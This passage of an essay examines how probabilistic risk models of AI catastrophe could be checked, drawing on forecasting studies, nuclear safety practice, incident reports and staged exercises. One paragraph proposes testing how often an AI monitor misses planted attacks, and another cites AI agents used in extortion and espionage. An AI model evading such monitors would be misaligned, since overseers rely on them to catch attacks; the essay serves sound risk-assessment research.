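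Some evidence also suggests that precise probabilities can contain real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding more than 888,000 geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate, especially those by the best forecasters. But these forecasters could learn from their mistakes because events soon settled the questions, and nobody gets that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

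Numerical estimates are easier to justify when analysts use them to compare options. Siu and colleagues point out that the difference between two estimates from the same reactor model is less sensitive to many uncertainties than either estimate alone, because the same error affects both. This advantage disappears if the model omits something that differs between the options, for example if a new pump makes fires more likely but the model doesn't include fires.

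Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That is plausible, because building a model can uncover weaknesses that operators then fix. But the safety gains don't show that the models' total risk estimates were right, and in nuclear power they probably were not. Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with requirements that apply whatever the estimated probability.

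### Partial tests for AI

The early steps in a simulated catastrophe may happen within a few years, so parts of a model can be checked without waiting for the catastrophe itself. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the early questions and found little relationship between participants' accuracy on them and their beliefs about long-term risk. Early scores can therefore reveal bad inputs, but not whose estimate of the catastrophe is right.

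The AI Futures Project has also scored its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In early 2026, it judged that measurable progress during 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. This tests the scenario's early pace, when the steady and accelerating curves are still close together. It provides much less evidence about the later years, when the choice of curve matters most.

Scoring events one at a time can also miss errors in how they are linked. In the example network, an analyst who wrongly treats a flaw and a failed response as independent will still predict the correct overall rate for each, 19% and 30%. The error appears only in how often the response fails after a flaw, which is 41% rather than the 30% the analyst expects. Separating those two rates by two standard errors would take about 80 flaws, or about 420 years of annual records in the example.

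Incident reports offer more cases but rarely a complete count. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in 2025. They also describe a state-sponsored spying campaign later that year in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Such cases can refute a model that treats these attacks as practically impossible. To check a predicted success rate, an analyst would also need to know how many attacks failed, and victims and developers may never detect the failed ones. Touzet and colleagues say future research needs to develop a validated way to translate laboratory test results into real-world risk.

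Staged exercises make it possible to count successes as well as failures. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, several teams applied each of the methods being tested for predicting human error. The study compared their predictions with the performance of real crews in simulated accidents at an American plant's training simulator. It recorded every crew's result, including the successes, but had too few crews to measure the accuracy of small probabilities. AI developers could run a similar test by having analysts predict how often an AI monitor will miss a planted attack, then running the attacks. The result would apply only to attacks like the planted ones.

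No one seems to have published a full counterpart to the ammonia exercise for AI, with separate teams building their own models of the same scenario. The closest comparison comes from the reviews of Carlsmith's report, in which reviewers gave overall probabilities from far below 1% to more than 77%. Most of them used Carlsmith's six steps, so their answers reveal disagreement about the inputs but little about what a different model would have given. A better exercise would copy the two rounds of the ammonia exercise, with teams working first from their own definitions and then from shared ones. This would show how much of their disagreement was about AI and how much was about the meaning of the question.
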